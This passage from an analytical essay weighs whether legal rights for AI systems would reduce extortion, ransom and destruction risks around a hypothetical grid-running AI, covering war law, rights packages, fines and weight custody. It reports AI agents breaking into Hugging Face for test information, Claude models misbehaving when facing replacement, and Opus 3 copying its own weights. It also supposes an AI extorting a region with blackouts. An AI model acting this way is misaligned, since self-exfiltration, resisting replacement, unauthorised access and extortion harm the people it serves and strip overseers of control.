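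Another AI system might be harder to deter, particularly if it had no rights and expected to be deleted anyway. It could gain by wiping the grid AI's weights if this freed computers for its own use. It could also do the damage without hostility, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to get information about a test. Giving rights to only some advanced systems could leave them exposed to harm from the rest.

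### People hostile to AI

A few people have already used violence or threats. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco offices to stay inside after a threat from a man previously associated with the activist group Stop AI. In April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Police arrested a man who had gone on to threaten OpenAI's headquarters, and prosecutors said he carried a document warning that AI would cause human extinction. That month, someone also fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres.

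These incidents suggest at least two grievances, fear of extinction and anger about local building projects. Investigators haven't publicly connected any of the incidents to AI rights, which no system yet has.

Legal recognition could still give some people a new motive to destroy an AI system. The first AI to become a natural person in law would be famous, which could make it a target for attackers who want attention. Someone who believed that AI might kill everyone could also turn to violence if they concluded that the law no longer allowed the system to be switched off. They would have less reason to conclude this if public authorities could still use an off-switch.

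Heavier penalties would do least to deter people who think they are saving humanity, since they may accept prison, whereas a gang weighs a prison sentence against the ransom. Good locks and a copy of the weights in another city would probably protect the grid AI better. If the attacker knew about the copy, he might see no point in attacking.

### What the law of war would protect

States also attack data centres. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Iran's Fars news agency linked the Bahrain strike to the support such centres might give the enemy's military and intelligence work. An AI system that shared a building with a military customer could be destroyed in an attack that was not aimed at it.

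The law of armed conflict has separate rules for people and for things. The main ones are in a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States hasn't ratified the treaty but accepts many of its principles as customary law.

| Category | When an enemy may target it |
|---|---|
| Civilian person | Only while taking a direct part in the fighting |
| Member of the armed forces | At any time, except after surrender or when incapacitated |
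| Civilian object | Never, unless it becomes a military objective |
| Military objective | When destroying it offers a definite military advantage |

An object becomes a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action. Even then, an attacker must call off a strike if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. At present, the grid AI and its data centres are objects. If they kept a naval base running, an enemy could argue that they were military objectives, but it would have to weigh the military gain against the harm a blackout would do to two million people.

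As a civilian person, the AI would be much like an engineer at a power station. Supplying electricity to a base doesn't normally count as taking part in the fighting, so the enemy couldn't legally target the engineer. It could still bomb the station if the station was a military objective, but the engineer's likely death would count as civilian harm. The AI's destruction would count too, though a commander who knew of a backup might reasonably give that loss little weight.

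Domestic recognition alone wouldn't bring this about. The treaty's drafters had human beings in mind, and an enemy needn't accept another country's decision to include software. Legal personality does little on its own. Companies are legal persons almost everywhere, yet their factories remain objects in war.

An AI that guided missiles would gain even less from personhood. If the law classed it as a thing, it would be a military objective. If it were a civilian, it would lose its protection from attack while it took part in the fighting. If it were a member of the armed forces, it would be a lawful target even when idle.

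An AI used in war would gain protection from human-equivalent rights only once it stopped fighting. The laws of war protect soldiers who have surrendered or are unconscious, and an AI that its operators had switched off might have a similar claim. But the enemy would have to be sure that the AI was off and that no copy was still guiding missiles.

Personhood could matter more in a cyberattack that wiped the grid AI's weights but left the computers undamaged. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts concluded that data isn't an "object" under the law of war. On that view, the rule protecting civilian objects might not cover the weights, although an attack that caused a dangerous blackout would still break other rules. But if the enemy accepted that the AI was a civilian person, wiping its last copy would count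 as killing a civilian.

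## Which rights, with which limits, would reduce the danger?

A legislature could grant some human-equivalent rights and withhold others. The table compares four packages of rights for the grid AI, assuming that it has moderate power and that the region can't quickly replace it. The ratings are rough judgements based on the incentives described so far, since no AI system yet has any of these rights.

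| Package | Danger that others extort the AI | Danger that someone destroys it | Danger that it extorts others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rights | Low: it has no money, and its owner will pay no more than a replacement costs | High: its owner may delete it at will | High: it expects deletion anyway, so penalties hardly deter it |
| Protective rights only | Low to medium: it still has no money, but the state may feel bound to pay | Medium: deletion is illegal, but the law may not last | Medium: it can survive by obeying, but it has no property to lose |
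| Private-law rights only | High: it has money, and wiping it is only property damage | Medium: trading partners want it to survive, but a deleted AI can't sue | Medium: fines deter small threats, but not a demand worth far more than its savings |
| Full human-equivalent rights | Medium: the ransom is largest, but so is the penalty for seizing it | Low once the law is in force, except from hostile states; higher just before | High: it has much to lose, but it can lawfully stop work, copy itself and prepare in private |

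No package is best in every column. Protective and private-law rights partly make up for each other's weaknesses. A heavy penalty for seizing the AI makes its money harder to extort, and having money gives the AI another reason to behave. The grid AI would probably be safer with both than with either alone. The full package adds rights such as privacy, which would be more useful to an AI that wanted to threaten people than to one trying to avoid kidnappers.

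### Company or natural person?

Salib and Goldstein model the private-law rights they propose for AI systems on the rights of companies, which are also intelligent non-human agents whose goals can differ from those of the people around them.

Corporate personhood has a serious gap as protection against destruction, because the legal person would be the company and not the AI, as with the rivers. If the company that owned the grid AI's weights couldn't pay its debts, a liquidator might sell the weights to a competitor that wanted to shut the AI down. The state could also dissolve the company. Alexander and Simon quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says corporate personhood "barely touches the problem of slavery and murder".

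They also argue that the power to dissolve a company is already an off-switch for it. But dissolving a company doesn't stop a program. Copies of the grid AI could keep running on foreign servers afterward.

Alexander and colleagues argue for considering natural personhood on the grounds of legal coherence, the requirement that the law make sense as a whole. The rule that people are liable for harm done by an object works well only while they control the object and can predict what it will do. The rule would be harder to apply to autonomous robots that people wanted to marry, emancipate or name in their wills. Courts might improvise exceptions that vary from country to country.

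Legal coherence matters somewhat for preventing ransom and destruction, because a penalty deters a gang only if the gang can foresee it. But a legislature could pass a clear law against wiping an AI's weights without making the AI a legal person. Many countries already punish cruelty to animals, which aren't legal persons.

Natural personhood would belong to the AI itself, and no state could lawfully revoke it. The protection it gave the AI would still depend on where the AI was. Governments sometimes deport non-citizens instead of detaining them, and Alexander and Simon note exceptions to the usual procedural protections in such cases. For the grid AI, deportation might mean being moved to servers in a country that treated it as property.

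The criteria for natural personhood may also favour systems that make good hostages. Alexander and Simon think a lasting identity could be easiest to certify in a robot that keeps its memory in its own hardware and can't be backed up. A kidnapper could demand a large ransom for such a robot because nobody could restore it if it were destroyed.

Corporate rights are safer for a government to experiment with because it can withdraw them, but that also makes them less reassuring to an AI. A reasonable compromise for the grid AI might be to give it corporate rights for trade and make it a crime to destroy its last copy, though a government could still repeal these protections.

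### Self-improvement, copying and privacy

Salib and Goldstein would withhold some rights even from an AI that could own property and trade. They judge these rights by their effect on human safety and accept that AI welfare may eventually matter too.

A right to self-improvement would be comparable to the right to public education in some American state constitutions. Unlike people, who learn slowly, an AI might become far more capable in a short time. People who expected this would have a reason to attack first, so the AI would be less able to trust them to respect its other rights.

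A right to reproduce, which the US Supreme Court has called "one of the basic civil rights of man", could increase the danger. Raising a child takes years, while copying an AI is about as easy as copying a file. Without oversight, AI systems could soon outnumber people many times over, and copies that worked together might find an attack more attractive than trade.

Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems broad privacy, because an AI could use it to hide new abilities. Two sides that misjudge each other's strength find it harder to reach a settlement. In the earlier example, war would destroy 20 percent of all resources. If each side thought it had a 70 percent chance of winning, each would expect to get 56 percent of the original total by fighting, and no peaceful division could give both that much.

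Salib has argued elsewhere that AI systems with goals would have reasons not to improve themselves rapidly or copy themselves. If he is right, denying them the right to do either would harm them little, but it would also prevent little self-improvement or copying.

An AI denied the right to copy itself could be easier to destroy or hold to ransom, because it couldn't make its own backups. But Salib and Goldstein object to replication without oversight, so the law could still allow a supervised backup that stayed switched off.

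### Duties and penalties

Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to private-law rights to stop a moderate-power AI from becoming strong enough to ignore people. The AI couldn't upgrade itself without human oversight, and it couldn't buy weapons or invest in political influence. A stricter rule would forbid it from getting better at certain tasks that people still do best, so that it would continue to depend on people. That rule would give up some of the gains from trade.

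One proposal would make the AI's duties enforceable by adapting the reporting rules for public companies. The AI might have to record how it used its computing power, cooperate with monitors and give regulators copies of its weights.

These reports could help kidnappers. A gang could use a public register of the grid AI's assets to decide how much to demand, and a regulator's copy of the weights would be one more copy to steal. Regulators could reduce both risks by keeping the financial reports confidential and inspecting the weights at the AI's own data centres.

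Salib and Goldstein would base the fines on how useful a violation was to the AI, not on the harm it did. Suppose an upgrade raises the AI's chance of winning a prize of 5000 by one percentage point, which makes the upgrade worth 50. If regulators catch and reverse one upgrade in four, the AI can expect to gain 37.5 from upgrading, before any fine. To deter the upgrade, the fine must be more than 150, which is the profit from 50 honest trades in their model.

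Smaller violations would bring smaller fines. An AI that owned less than 150 would also have to face another penalty, such as a ban from certain kinds of business. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that excessive penalties could make ordinary trade impossible, but they expect very competent systems to comply fairly easily.

### Would this still be human-equivalent?

A package of rights without privacy or reproduction isn't human-equivalent, because the law treats both as basic human rights. Salib and Goldstein don't claim otherwise. They also take no firm position on whether AI systems should be allowed to vote, and suggest that denying an AI privacy might not wrong it if it didn't value privacy for its own sake.

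A state could instead recognise the full set of human rights and then restrict the dangerous ones. This would fit Alexander and Simon's approach, since courts already limit one person's rights to protect another's. The government would then have to defend each restriction in court, such as a limit on the grid AI's right to copy itself. If the AI had no such right to begin with, it would have to persuade the legislature to grant one.

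The two approaches conflict over access to the weights. Alexander and Simon suggest that an AI person's right to continued existence might include a right to a single, unified identity, which they derive from the human right to privacy. A regulator that demanded a working copy of the AI might violate that right.

### When to grant rights

Salib and Goldstein argue that AI systems should have private-law rights by the time the first moderate-power system appears. Nobody knows when that will be. They cite a survey in which thousands of AI researchers put the chance of human-level AI at 10 percent by 2027 and 50 percent by 2047.

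They would rather grant rights too early than too late, because they see little danger in granting rights to systems that people can still control and think doing so early would signal peaceful intentions. If trading with weak systems turned out to be more profitable than exploiting them, people would give up nothing by granting rights, but the grant would still show AI systems that people had good reason to prefer trade.

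They suggest that the best time to grant these rights might be as soon as AI systems can use them to their own benefit. Children can usually cancel their contracts because they are prone to foolish bargains, and today's AI systems sometimes make foolish bargains too. For an AI with a bank account, competence should include resisting fraud, because a gang that could trick it out of its savings wouldn't need to kidnap it.

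Property rights and legal protection against seizure should start at the same time. If the grid AI could own property years before the law punished anyone for seizing the AI, it would be a rich and poorly protected target during those years. Owners should get little notice of these changes, because some might delete their systems before the rights take effect.

### Waiting, or never building such systems

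One argument for waiting is that rights might be hard to withdraw. If Salib and Goldstein are right that people would override AI rights after a disaster, that may reassure people, but it would also put AI systems that have done nothing wrong at risk. The grid AI could lose its property because an unrelated system had attacked a city.

Waiting would give researchers time to work out which systems count as individuals and how to check what they want. But a moderate-power system could arrive while it was still legally property, and a legislature might then be too slow to change the law.

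A ban on building such systems would avoid the problem, if it held. Schwitzgebel and fellow philosopher Mara Garza have proposed the narrower rule that developers should avoid creating systems whose moral status is unclear. Bengio and his colleagues have proposed a "Scientist AI", which Alexander and Simon describe as being very good at solving problems but having as few lasting goals and ways to act on the world as possible.

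A Scientist AI would have little to bargain for and few ways to threaten anyone. It could forecast electricity demand while engineers ran the grid. Controlling the supply minute by minute requires the power to act, though perhaps not long-term goals.

The main difficulty with a ban is enforcing it. Salib and Goldstein believe every leading AI company is trying to build systems that can pursue goals strategically in the real world. A single company or country that ignored the ban could recreate the problem, and a government that had made no other plans would have to improvise.

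### Promises to keep the weights

Some precautions don't require anyone to recognise an AI as a person. Anthropic promised in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) to keep the weights of all the models it releases publicly or uses significantly in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models when it retires them and record their preferences, but did not commit to acting on them. One reason was safety, because some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.

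thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised these steps as going beyond anything seen at other AI labs, but wanted practical ways to keep some access to old models. Anthropic has since done this for one of them. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying users could still use Opus 3 after its retirement in January 2026. The company also gave the model a newsletter, after it had asked to go on sharing its reflections. Anthropic made no similar promise for its other models, since the cost of keeping models available rises with their number. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* questions how much of this is philosophical caution and how much is marketing.

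Anthropic's promise to keep model weights makes it less likely to delete a model permanently, but the promise depends on trust in the company, since no model can sue to enforce it. The promise may also end if a state dissolves Anthropic. It wouldn't have protected OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, and it doesn't cover a model that Anthropic never releases and hardly uses.

It also doesn't stop the company from retraining a model. Sekatskaya describes an experiment in which Opus 3 tried to copy its own weights to another location 35 to 80 percent of the time in one setting, but only 0.5 percent of the time when it had no information about a new training objective. She quotes a reasoning log that includes an expression of fear about a change to the model's values. As with court-ordered retraining, storing a copy of the old weights might do little to address that fear.

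It is also unclear how much models object to retirement. Fiora Starlight (2026), writing for the research group Anima Labs, reports in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* that many older Claude models are strongly averse to it and newer ones much less so. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer, but better training could also explain the change. What models say about retirement is weak evidence either way, because Anthropic concedes that their answers can depend on context and on how much they trust the company.

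### Backups with an independent custodian

A copy held by an independent custodian, such as a university, could survive the developer's bankruptcy. Software customers already use a similar arrangement, called escrow, in which a third party keeps a program's source code in case the supplier fails. A custodian could protect the grid AI against gangs, hostile states and its own owner, provided the owner could not order the copy destroyed.

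The custodian would have to keep the copy safe and resist the temptation to run it. Several custodians could share this responsibility. Suppose five sites each hold an encrypted copy and one part of the key, and any three parts unlock a copy. If a gang has an independent 10 percent chance of breaking into each site, its chance of getting a usable copy is about 0.9 percent, compared with 41 percent if all five copies were unencrypted.

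The drawback is that wiping three sites would make the other two copies useless, so the gang's chance of destroying the backups would rise from 0.001 percent to about 0.9 percent. The added risk might be worth accepting if the main fear was that someone would mistreat a stolen copy, but not if it was that the AI would be lost for good.

The arrangement could fail if several custodians relied on the same security company, because one break-in might then expose them all. If the AI was dangerous, someone could use a backup to bring it back, so the custodians would need strict rules on who could restart it.

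Training might also make a stolen copy less useful to the thief. Anthropic states in its guidance for Claude that people who steal the model's weights have no legitimate authority over it, and that a stolen copy should do what Anthropic would want instead of obeying them. A skilled thief might be able to retrain the copy, though, and the guidance can't prevent anyone from mistreating it.

### Deals that a person can enforce

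An AI that is property can't sue, but a person might be able to enforce a deal for its benefit. American states let people set up trusts to care for their pets, and a person can ask a court to enforce those trusts. The grid AI's owner could similarly pay into a trust that would buy the AI computing time after its retirement, provided the AI kept the power on and reported its own faults.

A trust would give the AI less reason to threaten a blackout. It would also give the AI something to lose without giving it an account that a kidnapper could force it to empty, and the trust's terms could forbid ransom payments. But a $5m trust wouldn't deter a purely selfish AI that expected to extort and keep $600m.

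The AI would have to believe that the legal trust existed and have confidence in both its owner and the trustee. Researchers often test models with invented scenarios, so a real offer could look like another test. Anthropic promises to tell Claude what it needs to know about its situation, but Claude would still need some way to check what it was told.

Salib and Goldstein think companies are unlikely to give obsolete, less-aligned systems their own bank accounts unless the law requires it. They also think judges are unlikely to defy written law to enforce an AI's contracts. A trust run by people might avoid the enforcement problem, but a law like the one proposed in Ohio, which would attribute assets an AI generates to the people responsible for it, could make such a trust harder to set up.

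### Ransom rules and manual control

A ban on ransom payments, or an automatic freeze on large transfers, would make extorting the AI less profitable if banks acted quickly and the government made no exception during a blackout. The AI's supporters might still pay from abroad, as Italian families found ways to pay. A gang that couldn't collect might also wipe the AI's weights, so a ban is safer for an AI with a good backup.

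Having engineers who can run the grid by hand would weaken any threat that depended on a long blackout, whether from the AI, a gang or a hostile state. In the earlier example, a fallback that took three days instead of thirty cut the most an extortionist could demand by $540m. If the chance of such a threat was 1 percent a year, the region could justify spending up to $5.4m a year on the fallback alone.

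The region would have to trust the grid's operator to keep training people for an emergency that might never come. The fallback could fail if the manual controls ran through the same data centres as the AI, or if the operator relied on the AI to report whether the drills had worked.

Good manual control could also put the AI at greater risk, because an owner who can manage without a system has less reason to keep it. A region that trained its engineers to run the grid without the AI could offset some of this risk by promising to preserve the AI's weights. Preserving them would probably cost much less than training the engineers.
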